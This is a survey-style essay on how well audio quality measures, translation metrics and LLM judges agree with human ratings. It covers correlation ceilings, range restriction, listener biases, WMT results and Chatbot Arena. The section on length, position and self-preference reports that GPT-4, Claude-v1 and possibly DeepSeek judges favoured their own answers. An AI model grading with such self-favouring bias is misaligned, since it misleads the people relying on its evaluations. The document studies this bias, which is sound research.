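PEAQ is less strict because it compares only spectral magnitudes, but the magnitudes of two independent stretches of noise still differ at random. For ideal noise, the average squared difference is about 43% of the signal's power, or 3.7 dB below it. PEAQ's masking threshold in the highest bands is almost 7 dB below the signal, so the difference is about 3 dB above the threshold. That is enough for the Basic version to count the frame as disturbed, although a listener may hear nothing wrong.

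A measure could avoid this error by ignoring the exact pattern of noise. But it would still have to penalise a decoder that replaces a violin's high tones with noise, because listeners notice that easily. So it needs a way to predict which details a listener would miss.

### The perception-distortion trade-off

Blau and Michaeli (2017) proved in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* that accuracy and realism can conflict even if the measure of accuracy is very good. Their paper is about image restoration, but the mathematics also applies to sound.

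Let X be an original signal and X̂ a reconstruction made from incomplete information about it. The distortion is the average of Δ(X, X̂), where Δ can be any full-reference measure of error. Realism depends on something else, the distance d between the probability distribution of originals, p_X, and that of reconstructions, p_X̂. If this distance is zero, nobody can tell from an output alone whether it is an original or a reconstruction. The output may still differ greatly from its own original. The best realism possible at a given distortion D is

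P(D) = the smallest d(p_X, p_X̂) among all reconstruction methods whose average distortion is at most D.

Blau and Michaeli proved that P(D) never increases as D increases, and that it is convex for most common choices of d. Where the curve is falling, a method on it can become more accurate only by becoming less realistic, and vice versa. They also proved that minimising a distortion measure does not reliably produce realistic output when the original cannot be fully recovered. If a measure has a single best reconstruction method, that method may produce realistic output for one source of signals, but an arbitrarily small change in the source can make its output unrealistic. If several methods tie for the lowest distortion, at least one produces output with the wrong distribution.

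In a small example, the original is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the codec has stored nothing about which it was. Δ is the squared error, and d is the Wasserstein-2 distance, which measures how far the output values would have to move to match the distribution of originals.

| Decoder's output | Average squared error | Distance from the originals' distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 1 | 1 |
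| +0.5 or −0.5 at random | 1.25 | 0.5 |
| +1 or −1 at random | 2 | 0 |

These points lie on the curve P(D) = 1 − √(D − 1), so no decoder can do better on both error and realism. Always answering 0 gives the smallest error, but 0 never occurs among the originals. Random guessing gives perfectly realistic values but twice the error. For the cymbal, a decoder that leaves the hiss out has a lower squared error than one that replaces it with convincing new hiss.

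Perfect realism never requires more than twice the minimum squared error. *An Overview of Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory* (Chen and Khisti, 2026) gives the corresponding result for codecs at a fixed bit rate. The error exactly doubles if the whole sequence of samples must be realistic and the encoder and decoder share no random numbers. This can be achieved by keeping the most accurate encoder and changing only the decoder. If each sample only has to follow the right distribution by itself, the increase in error can be much smaller. For independent samples from a bell curve, stored at one bit each, the paper's formula gives an increase of only about 7%.

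A poor codec may be far enough from the limit set by the trade-off to improve in both accuracy and naturalness. Blau and Michaeli compared 16 programs that enlarge images, using several full-reference measures and a no-reference measure of naturalness. Accuracy and naturalness could improve together far from the limit, but close to it, the more accurate programs produced less natural images. If audio codecs behave similarly, a full-reference measure that worked well on older codecs could rank the best new ones in the wrong order.

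That risk is greatest when listeners judge naturalness without hearing the original. In a MUSHRA test, listeners grade against the original, so the theorem does not imply that a full-reference measure will disagree with them. Such a measure can succeed if it ignores differences people cannot hear, as SCOREQ's good results on neural speech codecs suggest. Blau and Michaeli recommend reporting a full-reference and a no-reference measure side by side. For a neural codec, this would show whether output with a low full-reference score sounds unnatural or only differs from the original.

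## How noise and range limit any correlation with human scores

Random error in listeners' votes limits the correlation any measure can reach, even one that predicts true quality perfectly. The correlation also depends on how widely the codecs differ in quality, and on whether researchers compare scores for single recordings or averages for each codec.

### The best correlation an oracle could reach

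Pieper and Voran (2026), in *Bounds on Agreement between Subjective and Objective Measurements*, calculate the upper limit on correlation by imagining an oracle that knows the true quality of every recording. They assume only that votes are right on average, so the mean vote for a recording would approach its true quality, Y, as more people graded it. In a real test, the mean opinion score (MOS) of n votes, X, estimates Y.

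Votes for the same recording scatter around Y, and averaging n independent votes divides the variance of that scatter by n. If v is the variance of the votes, averaged over all recordings, then the MOS values vary across the test by

Var(X) = Var(Y) + v/n

The voting errors are uncorrelated with true quality, so the covariance of X and Y is simply Var(Y). Dividing it by the product of the standard deviations gives the correlation:

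ρ(X, Y) = Var(Y) / √(Var(X) × Var(Y)) = √(Var(Y) / Var(X)) = √((Var(X) − v/n) / Var(X))

Researchers can work out the last expression from the votes alone, without knowing the true quality of anything.

In VCC18, a set of speech ratings on a 1-to-5 scale, the MOS values have a variance of 0.79 and each recording has 4 votes. The dataset does not include the variance of the votes, so Pieper and Voran use 0.64, the average from 18 other tests. The noise variance is then 0.64/4 = 0.16, which leaves 0.79 − 0.16 = 0.63 and puts the ceiling on the correlation at √(0.63/0.79) = 0.89. A measure that reaches 0.88 on VCC18 therefore has almost no room to improve there. With 16 votes per recording, the noise variance would fall to 0.04 and the ceiling would rise to √(0.63/0.67) = 0.97.

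The 0.89 is uncertain because it relies on a borrowed vote variance, and vote variance ranges from 0.42 to 0.93 across the 18 tests. Pieper and Voran also model votes as binomial, with variance (Y − 1)(5 − Y)/4, which is 0 at both ends of the scale and 1 in the middle. This lowers the ceiling for VCC18 to 0.85. The model overestimated the vote variance in 17 of the 18 tests, so 0.85 is probably too low. The overestimate may occur because people rarely call a middling recording "bad" or "excellent".

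For the 18 tests, which cover speech, images and video, the ceilings on correlation range from 0.86 to 0.99. The lowest is for a test with only about 3.5 votes per recording. A measure can exceed the ceiling by luck on one test, but not consistently, unless it has trained on the same votes and learned their noise. The same limit applies when people grade a language model's output, and it falls as raters disagree more.

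### Why noise does not explain PEAQ's worst results

By the same derivation, if a measure's errors are unrelated to the voting errors, its correlation with the MOS is its correlation with true quality multiplied by the ceiling. On VCC18, where the ceiling is 0.89, a measure that correlates at 0.90 with true quality should correlate at about 0.80 with the MOS (0.90 × 0.89).

In the speech test by Lanzendörfer and Grötschla, PEAQ's correlation with the listeners' average scores was 0.15. Voting noise could reduce a true correlation of 0.90 to 0.15 only if the highest correlation any measure could reach with those averages were about 0.17. That is almost impossible, because SCOREQ reached 0.94 with the same averages. If the limit is about 0.94, PEAQ's correlation with true quality is still only 0.16.

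Calculating an exact ceiling for this test requires the variance of its own votes. The figure of 0.64 applies only to votes from 1 to 5. Rescaling it to MUSHRA's longer scale would not guarantee the right value, because votes may scatter differently under that protocol.

The grades of the 7 kHz anchor allow a rough estimate of how much listener noise limits the correlation. On speech, the anchor averaged 40.3, with a 95% margin of 3.2 points. If that margin was calculated by treating the 121 ratings (11 listeners, 11 excerpts) as independent, single ratings have a standard deviation of about 18 points. Averaging over 11 listeners leaves a noise variance of 18²/11 = 29. If the averages for the 66 recordings have a standard deviation of, say, 20 points, the highest correlation a measure can be expected to reach is √((400 − 29)/400) = 0.96.

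Even this may be slightly too low, because the same people graded every recording. Someone who scores everything ten points lower than the others adds to the variance of the votes, but lowers every recording's average equally, so the correlation doesn't change.

### Halving the spread of quality

Correlations also fall when the codecs in a test are similar in quality. R Documentation's *Correct correlations for restriction of range*, a page about a statistics program, gives the standard formula for estimating a correlation over a full range from one over a restricted range. Solved in the other direction, it is

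r = uR / √(1 − R² + u²R²)

where R is the correlation over the full range and u is the restricted standard deviation divided by the full one. If R is 0.90 and u is 0.5, then r = 0.45 / √(0.19 + 0.2025) = 0.72.

Halving the spread of quality lowers a correlation of 0.90 to about 0.72, even though the measure is as accurate as before. At 0.90, differences in quality account for 81% of the variance in the measure's scores, and errors account for the other 19%. Halving the spread divides the variance due to quality by four, from 81 to about 20, but leaves the variance due to errors at 19. Quality then accounts for about 52% of the total variance, and the correlation is the square root of 0.52, or about 0.72.

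The formula assumes that the relationship is linear and, according to the CBU statistics Wiki, equally accurate in the wide and narrow ranges. PEAQ's S-shaped output does not meet that condition near the ends of its scale. The formula also assumes that researchers selected the codecs directly by their score on one of the two variables. Le and Schmidt (2006) point out that direct selection is rare. Researchers are more likely to choose codecs by reputation or bit rate, so the 0.72 is only a rough guide.

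The effect appears in real data. Ragano, Becerra Martinez and Hines (2024), in *Beyond Correlation*, divided a database of coded speech into four groups by MOS. PESQ's correlation with listener scores was 0.84 over the whole database but substantially lower within the groups.

A narrow range of quality cannot explain PEAQ's result on neural codecs either. By the formula, a correlation of 0.90 would fall to 0.15 only if the spread of quality shrank to about a fourteenth of its original size, and Lanzendörfer and Grötschla's systems differed widely in quality. A narrow range would also have lowered SCOREQ's correlation, because SCOREQ graded the same recordings.

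### Single recordings and codec averages

Averaging over many recordings usually raises a correlation, but only as far as the measure's bias allows. Suppose the true quality of a group of codecs has a standard deviation of 0.5 grades, each codec sounds equally good on every excerpt, and the listeners' scores are exact. For each recording, the measure makes a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. It also misjudges each codec by a fixed amount, with a standard deviation of 0.25 across codecs. The correlations are:

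| Scores compared | Variance of quality | Random error | Fixed error | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single recordings | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.67 |
| Averages over 25 recordings | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.0625 | 0.88 |
| Averages over unlimited recordings | 0.25 | 0 | 0.0625 | 0.89 |

The first 25 recordings remove nearly all the noise, and only the fixed error remains.

Huang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *The VoiceMOS Challenge 2024*, report a similar gap for programs that predict ratings of artificial speech without a reference. The test covered 46 systems, roughly the best quarter of a set of 187. The organisers' baseline had a Pearson correlation of 0.51 for single recordings and 0.75 for system averages. One of the two best entries reached 0.69 and 0.94. All eight predictors, including the baseline, did better on system averages. When the organisers narrowed the test to the best 23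 systems, the baseline's correlations fell to 0.42 and 0.61, as expected with a restricted range, but those of the best entries fell much less.

System-level agreement can also be lower than item-level agreement. A measure might give lower scores to excerpts that are hard to code, and so correlate well with listener scores across single recordings, without showing which codec is better.

System-level correlations also rest on few data points. With 17 codecs, an observed correlation of 0.80 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.52 to 0.92. In simulations by Ragano and colleagues, the coefficients stabilized at around 100 data points, but many of the databases they list have only 25 to 60 conditions.

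### Choosing between two close systems

An engineer monitoring a broadcast for faults needs good item-level agreement, because one bad recording matters. Someone choosing between two codecs for a streaming service needs system-level agreement, because the choice depends on average quality across everything the service will carry. But if the two codecs are close in quality, an ordinary system-level correlation overstates how well the measure can distinguish them, because most of that correlation can come from pairs that are easy to tell apart.

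Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, measured how much easily ranked pairs of systems affect the correlation. They studied automatic scores that compare a program's summary of a news article with one written by a person. One of these scores, BERTScore, had a Kendall correlation of 0.77 with human judgments over all pairs of 16 systems, but only 0.42 over the fifth of pairs with the closest BERTScores.

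ROUGE, an older score that counts shared word sequences, did worse. For systems less than 0.5 points apart, its correlation was 0.08 on one dataset and 0 on another. Without ties, a Kendall correlation of 0.08 means that ROUGE ordered 54% of the pairs correctly, while random guessing would average 50%. Yet the recent papers that Deutsch and colleagues surveyed reported an average improvement of only 0.5 points.

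The estimates for close pairs are uncertain because a fifth of the pairs among 16 systems is only 24, and the human judgments may be too noisy to show which of two similar systems is better. Deutsch and colleagues therefore recommend collecting more judgments that compare similar systems directly.

A person choosing between two codecs with similar scores needs to know how often listeners prefer the higher-rated codec when the difference is that small. The correlations reported by Lanzendörfer and Grötschla and by Mack and colleagues are weak evidence of this, because they concern single recordings over a wide range of quality.

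Ragano and colleagues propose an index that considers only pairs of samples whose listener scores have non-overlapping 95% confidence intervals. The index is the share of those pairs that a measure puts in the right order. On a database of faults in internet calls, ViSQOL ordered 90% of these pairs correctly and PESQ 95%. The index varied less than the usual correlations when the researchers changed the listeners or narrowed the range. However, it depends on the precision of the listening test. If a test has few listeners, the intervals are wide and only the easiest pairs remain, which can make a measure look better than it is.

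### Noise in people, bias in measures

Wei and Jia (2021), in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, treat a human evaluation as an unbiased but noisy estimate, and an automatic score as a biased but steady one. They tested how often each picks the better of two machine-translation systems. BERTScore disagreed with the human choice for 10.2% of pairs. Bias accounted for 8.6 percentage points, the limited number of test sentences for 1.3, and noise in the human judgments for 0.3. Adding test sentences would therefore have reduced the disagreement only slightly.

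A consistent measure with a small bias can be more accurate than a small group of people. In Wei and Jia's data, BERTScore was about as accurate as a human evaluation with 600 judgments per system. Wei and Jia calculate that detecting a one-point difference between systems on a scale from 0 to 100 takes at least 10,000 judgments, even if annotators always give a sentence exactly the score it deserves. This is because some sentences are harder to translate than others, and only a large sample averages out those differences.

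These calculations, like Pieper and Voran's ceiling, assume that human judgments are right on average. If all the listeners in a test share a bias, the assumption fails, and adding listeners with the same bias does not help.

### Biases that listeners share

Listeners share a tendency to use the whole scale whatever they hear, so a recording's score depends partly on the other recordings in the test. Cooper and Yamagishi (2023), in *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, ran the listening tests that supplied the ratings for the VoiceMOS challenge. They began with 187 systems that people had already graded together, and had new listeners grade only the best 93, 46, 23 or 11. In the test with 11 systems, the lowest-rated system scored 1.28 points below its original mean opinion score, although its recordings had not changed.

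The narrower test also found significant differences in 25 of the 55 possible pairs of the 11 systems, while the original ratings had shown only 2. Listeners no longer had to leave room on the scale for bad systems, so they could express smaller differences between good ones.

Two listening tests can disagree almost as much as a listening test and a mediocre measure. In new tests of the same 11 systems, average scores correlated at 0.85 with the original averages when listeners heard the 11 among 93 systems, but only at 0.42 when they heard the 11 alone. A measure that reaches 0.42 on such a small set may agree with one group of listeners as well as another group would.

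MUSHRA's anchors are meant to keep the scale fixed, but they do not fully prevent this bias. Cooper and Yamagishi cite an experiment in which the anchors stayed the same but the scores still changed with the number of good and bad recordings in the test.

The anchors can also introduce bias, as Dick and colleagues found when they enlarged ODAQ. They trained two groups of eight students at Ball State University, none of whom had experience with MUSHRA. Both groups heard the same training material over two weeks, including the standard 3.5 kHz and 7 kHz anchors, but the instructor used the word "anchors" with only one group.

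In the test, the filtered versions were usually anchors beside recordings with some other fault, but in some trials they were part of a series of recordings filtered at different frequencies. The students who had learned the word graded them more than 10 points lower when they were anchors than when they were part of a series. The other students graded them similarly in both cases, as did the 26 experienced listeners from the original ODAQ tests. Each group had only eight students, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

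The usual checks would not have caught this bias. The students who knew the word "anchor" recognised the hidden reference and graded the other recordings as consistently as their peers did. ITU's screening rule excludes people who grade the 7 kHz anchor too high, but not those who grade it too low. Its instructions for listeners use the word "anchor", so a laboratory could produce the bias by following them. Recruiting more students and training them in the same way would have narrowed the confidence interval but left the average biased.

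A shift of this kind can change how accurate a measure appears. PEAQ already penalises missing treble less than listeners do, so if listeners graded the anchors 10 points lower, PEAQ's scores for them would look even less accurate. Dick and colleagues avoided this by excluding the anchors and hidden references from their correlations for ODAQ.

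## Comparisons of automatic scores with human ratings of AI output

Research on machine translation uses the same design as the codec comparisons. People grade the output of many translation systems, an algorithm scores the same output, and researchers measure how well the two sets of scores agree. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) has run such comparisons every year since 2007. Its researchers call an automatic measure a metric and a graded item a segment, which can be a sentence or several paragraphs.

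### BLEU

The standard metric for most of that time was BLEU, published in 2002. It counts the word sequences that a system's translation shares with a reference, which is a translation by a person. Let p₁ be the share of the output's words that also occur in the reference, p₂ the share of its two-word sequences, and so on up to p₄. A repeated sequence counts only as often as it occurs in the reference. Then

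BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

The brevity penalty, BP, is 1 if the output is at least as long as the reference. If the output is shorter, BP is e^(1 − r/c), where r is the number of words in the reference and c is the number in the output. Without this penalty, a system could score well by translating only the easiest words.

Suppose the reference is "The committee approved the new budget on Monday" and a system writes "The committee rejected the new budget on Monday". The output shares 7 of its 8 words with the reference, 5 of its 7 two-word sequences, 3 of its 6 three-word sequences and 2 of its 5 four-word sequences. The product of these shares is 1/8, and BLEU is its fourth root, 0.59, although the meaning is reversed. "On Monday the panel passed the new budget" is a good translation, but it shares no four-word sequence with the reference, so its BLEU is 0. Researchers add up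 the counts over a whole test set, where such errors partly cancel out, and usually multiply the score by 100.

Like the signal-to-noise ratio in audio, BLEU penalizes every departure from the reference, even those that don't matter to a reader. It can also underrate one type of system. BLEU's correlation with human scores for English and German was low for most of the years from 2006 to 2012. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020) suggest in *Tangled up in BLEU* that this may be because strong rule-based systems, which tended to get low BLEU scores, competed in those years. PESQ similarly underrates neural codecs when a test mixes them with conventional ones.

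### How outlying systems inflated BLEU's correlation

Mathur and colleagues reanalysed WMT's 2019 data at system level. People had rated translations on a scale from 0 to 100, typically giving each system 1,500 to 2,500 ratings. The researchers called a system an outlier if its human score was unusually far from the median, and compared Pearson correlations with and without the outliers. YiSi-1 uses a neural network to compare the meaning of the output with the reference, and YiSi-2 compares it with the source text.

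| Language pair | Systems | Outliers | BLEU | YiSi-1 | YiSi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 22 | 2 | 0.97 → 0.81 | 0.99 → 0.92 | 0.92 → −0.01 |
| English to Kazakh | 11 | 2 | 0.85 → 0.58 | 0.99 → 0.89 | 0.34 → 0.69 |
| Gujarati to English | 11 | 1 | 0.83 → 0.97 | 0.92 → 1.00 | −0.57 → 0.82 |

For English to German, BLEU seemed nearly as good as YiSi-1 until the researchers removed two systems. Among the remaining 20, YiSi-2's scores had no relation to human scores. The two systems had raised both BLEU's and YiSi-2's correlations with human scores, and the poor FAAC encodings in the 2014 listening test probably did the same for PEAQ. For Gujarati, one bad system lowered most metrics' correlations because they scored it too high. Hines and colleagues found a similar effect with filtered anchors, whose removal greatly improved PEAQ's rank correlation.

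Correlations were erratic in small groups of systems. For German to English, BLEU's correlation with human ratings was 1 among the systems ranked second to fifth and −1 among the top four, although the two groups share three systems. Mathur and colleagues concluded that the 10 to 15 systems typical of a language pair are too few to show whether metrics become less reliable as translations improve.

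They also examined 1,362 pairs of systems. Most papers published at the time reported gains of one or two BLEU points, but gains of that size matched a real improvement in human ratings only about half the time. About a quarter of the pairs three to five points apart were still of similar quality. Deutsch and colleagues' results for ROUGE show the same weakness in summarisation. Using several metrics gave limited protection, because the other four metrics in the comparison also got more than half of each metric's wrong decisions wrong.

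### Trained metrics and LLM judges

COMET-22 is a neural metric that takes the source text, the translation and the reference as input. Its developers trained it on human ratings, including those from WMT's 2017 to 2019 campaigns, much as Dolby trained GMLv2 on listeners' scores.

An LLM judge needs no such training. The researcher writes a prompt with the original task, the output to grade, and criteria such as correctness, relevance and coherence. The prompt can also include a reference answer. The judge writes an assessment, and a program extracts the score from it. G-Eval, an early method described in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), had GPT-4 grade texts by filling in a form with explicit criteria. A judge can also compare two outputs and name the better one.

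The TransRubric method in Tencent Hunyuan Team's *Hy-MT3* (2026) is a recent example for translation. The judge reads the source text, the translation and any special instructions, lists each error with its type and severity, and then gives a score from 0 to 100. Human annotators work similarly under the MQM protocol, except that a formula computes the score from their errors. The formula deducts 5 points for a major error, 1 for a minor one and 0.1 for a punctuation error, so a translation with one major and three minor errors loses 8 points.

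### The WMT campaigns of 2025 and 2026

*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) compares dozens of metrics on 16 language pairs, with about 20 translation systems per pair.

At system level, they used soft pairwise accuracy, which accounts for how certain each ranking is. For each pair of systems, a significance test on the human scores gives a p-value for the claim that the first is better, and the same test on the metric's scores gives a second p-value. The agreement is 1 minus the difference between the two p-values. P-values of 0.02 and 0.30, for example, give an agreement of 0.72. The metric's result is the average agreement over all pairs.

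At segment level, the measure was how often a metric ranked two translations of the same text in the same order as people did, with credit for correctly predicted ties.

In 2026 the organisers used a contrastive annotation protocol and a different segment-level measure. For pairs of translations from the same annotation screen, they correlated the difference in human scores with the difference in the metric's scores. *Hy-MT3* reprints the results for eight priority language pairs. The 2025 figures below are averages over the 14 language pairs with references.

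| Metric | What it reads besides the translation | 2025, system | 2025, segment | 2026, system | 2026, segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge (GPT-4.1 in 2025, Gemini 3.6 Flash in 2026) | source | 0.849 | 0.489 | 0.924 | 0.736 |
| chrF (shared character sequences) | reference | 0.789 | 0.554 | 0.890 | 0.601 |
| spBLEU (BLEU on word fragments) | reference | 0.784 | 0.551 | 0.885 | 0.566 |
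| BERTScore | reference | 0.770 | 0.553 | 0.858 | 0.496 |
| COMET-22 | source and reference | 0.709 | 0.539 | 0.862 | 0.610 |
| COMETKiwi-22 | source | 0.526 | 0.484 | 0.724 | 0.426 |

LLM judges agreed best with people at system level in both years. Their 2026 result is strong, since a metric with no useful information has a soft pairwise accuracy of about 0.5. The organisers had checked this in 2025 with a network that predicts translation quality from the source text alone, and it scored 0.509.

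GPT-4.1 did badly at segment level in 2025. It scored 0.489, slightly below the 0.494 of another control network, which reads the translation but not the source or the reference. GPT-4.1 could check the translation against the source, yet it was no better at picking the translation that people preferred. References seem to have helped, since a judge using OpenAI's o3 model scored 0.549 with one and 0.499 without. SCOREQ likewise agreed better with listeners on music when it had the original recording.

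Lavie and colleagues were surprised that simple overlap metrics did well in 2025. They suggest this happened because the texts were longer and harder than in previous years, and because the translations varied more in quality as the campaign covered more languages. Systems optimised against neural metrics may also have lowered COMET-22's score, which rose to 0.770 when the organisers analysed a selected set of systems. The organisers had warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) that automatic scores might favour systems optimised in this way.

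By 2026 the best LLM judge was well ahead of overlap metrics at segment level too. Better models probably explain part of the change, because a judge built on the older Llama 3.3 reached only 0.510 in the same test. But the test had also changed. Translators wrote the 2025 references from scratch, whereas WMT (2026) announced that references would come from corrected machine translations or synthetic text, which may have put the metrics that rely on them at a disadvantage. Tencent's detailed rubric added little, since TransRubric with Gemini 3.6 Flash as the judge scored 0.744 at segment level and 0.920 at system level, almost the same as the simpler official entry.

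WMT calls these LLM judges reference-free, but unlike the no-reference audio measures, they use the source text, which establishes what the translation should mean. UTMOS and DNSMOS use only the codec's output, so their closest counterpart is the control network that uses only the translation.

Smaller models can also agree well with human ratings. Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues report in *CompactQE* that open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters reach system-level correlations higher than the agreement between human annotators. The 2026 campaign's official findings, listed in Machine Translate's *WMT26*, are subtitled "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators".

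Trained metrics can also work on languages they weren't fine-tuned on. *Open Machine Translation for Esperanto* (2026) compared metrics with human rankings of individual translations. COMET and a similar metric, MetricX, matched the human rankings best, although neither was fine-tuned on Esperanto. BLEU's agreement with the rankings was close to random for Spanish into Esperanto and moderately good in the other direction. COMET and MetricX transferred to Esperanto better than SCOREQ, used without a reference, transferred from speech to music.

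Comparing scores across languages is riskier. *XQ-MEval* (2026) tested nine metrics on translations of controlled quality and found that equally good translations received different scores in different languages. A system's average over many languages can therefore conflict with human judgment even if the metric ranks systems well within each language. Delgado and colleagues' stereo experiment had a similar result when trials mixed two processing methods.

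### Agreement with professional annotators

System-level results do not show whether a judge finds the same errors as an expert. Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, compared four language models with professional annotators at segment level. One of their datasets has three independent human annotations of each English-to-German and Chinese-to-English translation. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Unlike a correlation, α falls if one annotator is consistently harsher than another.

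On overall scores, human annotators agreed with each other more than the models agreed with them, except in Chinese-to-English translation, where Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with the annotators as much as they did with each other. All agreement, including between annotators, was well below 0.667, a common threshold for drawing even tentative conclusions.

The models did worst on minor errors. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of marked errors that the other annotator also marked and the share of the other annotator's errors that were found. A score of 1 means perfect agreement.

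| Errors | Two human annotators | A model and a human annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Any error, overlapping passages | 0.51 | 0.39 to 0.44 |
| Major errors | 0.45 | 0.31 to 0.43 |
| Minor errors | 0.33 | 0.12 to 0.17 |

As translation systems improve, their remaining errors become more minor, so these judges are weakest where users most need to tell good systems apart. Similarly, no-reference audio measures give nearly constant scores to the best neural codecs. People also have difficulty with small errors. When asked to identify error-free translations, two human annotators reached an F1 of only 0.10, and no model exceeded 0.15.

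The result depends on the design of the judge. Almaghout and colleagues gave each model one prompt without examples, turned off reasoning for two of the four models and set it to low effort for a third. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) presents ORBIT, a family of judges that can call a model several times for each translation. The strongest version located errors as well as experts did and ranked translations better than a less expert group of human assessors, at about a twentieth of the cost of expert annotation. The paper's new expert annotations cover English to Russian, and several of its design principles also worked for five other language directions.

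Tencent compared TransRubric with ten professional annotators on 217 source texts, each with three translations. Translation experts revised the annotators' scores and averaged them to determine which translation in each pair was better. TransRubric chose the better translation in 59.9% of pairs, compared with 54.7% for the average annotator, and did better than seven of the ten. The comparison probably favoured the annotators, because the correct answers were based on their own scores. Both TransRubric and the annotators had difficulty with these translations, since guessing would be right about half the time.

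Tencent also describes its judge, TransRubric, as far more consistent than people. When TransRubric scored the same translation ten times, the standard deviation was 3.3 points on average, compared with 15.6 across the ten annotators. But this compares one judge's repeated scores with the scores of ten different people. Some of the variation among people comes from differences in strictness, which can't be seen in repeated scores from a single judge. Consistency also doesn't guarantee accuracy, since PEAQ returns the same grade every time for the same audio and can still be wrong.

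Evidence from other fields suggests particular caution about replacing experts. Almaghout and colleagues cite a 2025 evaluation by Bavaresco and others, which tested 11 language models on 20 language tasks. No model was consistently best, and the models agreed more with non-experts than with experts.

### Chatbot Arena and the first agreement figures

Chatbots are harder to evaluate than translation systems because many questions have no single correct answer. Chatbot Arena asks the public instead. As *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes, a user types any question and receives answers from two anonymous models. The user votes for the better answer, and only then does the site reveal the models' names. The organisers turn the votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a strength. If models A and B have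 strengths a and b, the probability that a user prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)))

If model A has a strength of 1.0 and model B has a strength of 0.6, users prefer A about 60% of the time. The ranking can include models that users have never compared directly, as long as users have compared them with some of the same other models.

Arena does not hide a perfect answer or a deliberately bad one among the choices, as MUSHRA does with its hidden reference and anchors. It also has no rule like the one in BS.1116 that excludes listeners who cannot hear the differences. Users vote for the answers they like, and they may like a confident answer without noticing that it is wrong.

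*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) tested LLM judges against Arena votes and judgments from 58 experts. The experts compared answers from six models, ranging from the weak LLaMA-13B to GPT-4, to the open-ended questions in MT-bench. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with an expert on 85% of individual comparisons, while two experts agreed with each other on 81%. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%.

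An automatic judge can agree with people as often as they agree with each other and still make mistakes, because people make mistakes too. Suppose each expert independently picks the better answer with probability q. Two experts then agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², which is 0.81 if q is about 0.89. A perfect judge would agree with a single expert about 89% of the time. GPT-4 agreed with experts 85% of the time, which is between the two figures, so on these assumptions it was more accurate than a typical expert but not perfect. If GPT-4 and the experts shared a bias, however, their agreement would overstate its accuracy.

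Agreement also rose with the difference in strength between the models, from about 70% for similar models to nearly 100% for the most unequal pairs. Much of the overall agreement therefore came from easy comparisons, as with BERTScore in summarisation and PEAQ in the 2014 listening test.

### Length, position and self-preference

Zheng and colleagues also tested LLM judges for three biases. To test for position bias, they showed each pair of answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases. Claude-v1 did so in only 24%, mostly because it favoured whichever answer came first. Researchers can reduce this bias by running both orders and counting a win only if the verdicts agree. Listening tests that follow BS.1116 address the same risk in people by randomising which version is the hidden reference.

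To test for length bias, the researchers lengthened 23 answers containing lists by adding a reworded copy of the list, which contributed nothing new. GPT-4 preferred the padded answer in 9% of cases, while GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred it in 91%.

Even GPT-4-class judges had a substantial length bias in ordinary use. In the AlpacaEval benchmark, such a judge compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, told one model to answer the same questions either concisely or in detail. Its win rate ranged from 23% to 64%, depending only on that instruction.

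They corrected the bias with a logistic regression that predicts the judge's choice from the models, the question and the difference in length, then calculated each win rate as if the lengths were equal. If a model's quality adds 0.4 to the log-odds of winning and its longer answers add 0.6, the judge prefers it 73% of the time, since 1/(1 + e^(−1.0)) = 0.73. Without the length term, its win rate is 60%. The correction narrowed the range of win rates for concise and detailed answers to between 42% and 52%.

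At system level, the uncorrected benchmark already had a Spearman correlation of 0.94 with Chatbot Arena over 38 models. The correction raised it to 0.98, with a p-value of 0.07 for the difference. The uncorrected correlation was this high despite a bias that could move one model's win rate by about 40 percentage points. The models differed widely in quality, which makes their general order easy to predict. The high correlation also can't rule out a bias that the judge shares with Arena's users, who may themselves prefer longer answers.

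The evidence for self-preference was weaker. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10 percentage points higher than humans did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a win rate about 25 points higher. GPT-3.5 showed no such preference, and the judges also favoured some other models. Zheng and colleagues considered the data too limited to settle the question.

These figures are for models from 2023 and 2024, so they are weak evidence of how large the biases are today. *Hy-MT3* contains a more recent hint of self-preference. Tencent scored translations with TransRubric, using DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and a Qwen model as judges. Among models that reason before answering, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash came first with 94.1, two points ahead of the next model. When OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B was the judge, with a different prompt, DeepSeek came fourth and Claude Opus 5.5 came first. The change in rank suggests self-preference,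 but the leading models were all within about a point of each other under GPT-OSS-120B. DeepSeek also lost to Kimi K3.1 Pro under both setups when neither model reasoned first. There were no human ratings to check either setup against.

A problem similar to a model scoring its own output arises when an audio measure and a codec have the same developer or similar training data. GMLv2, for example, did very well on neural codecs that appear in its training data.

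### What a benchmark measures

PEAQ is designed to predict the grade that trained listeners would give under the BS.1116 rules. Benchmarks for "reasoning" or "safety" need an equally clear target before anyone can check whether their scores predict it. Psychologists call this the problem of construct validity, where a construct is a quality that nobody can measure directly.

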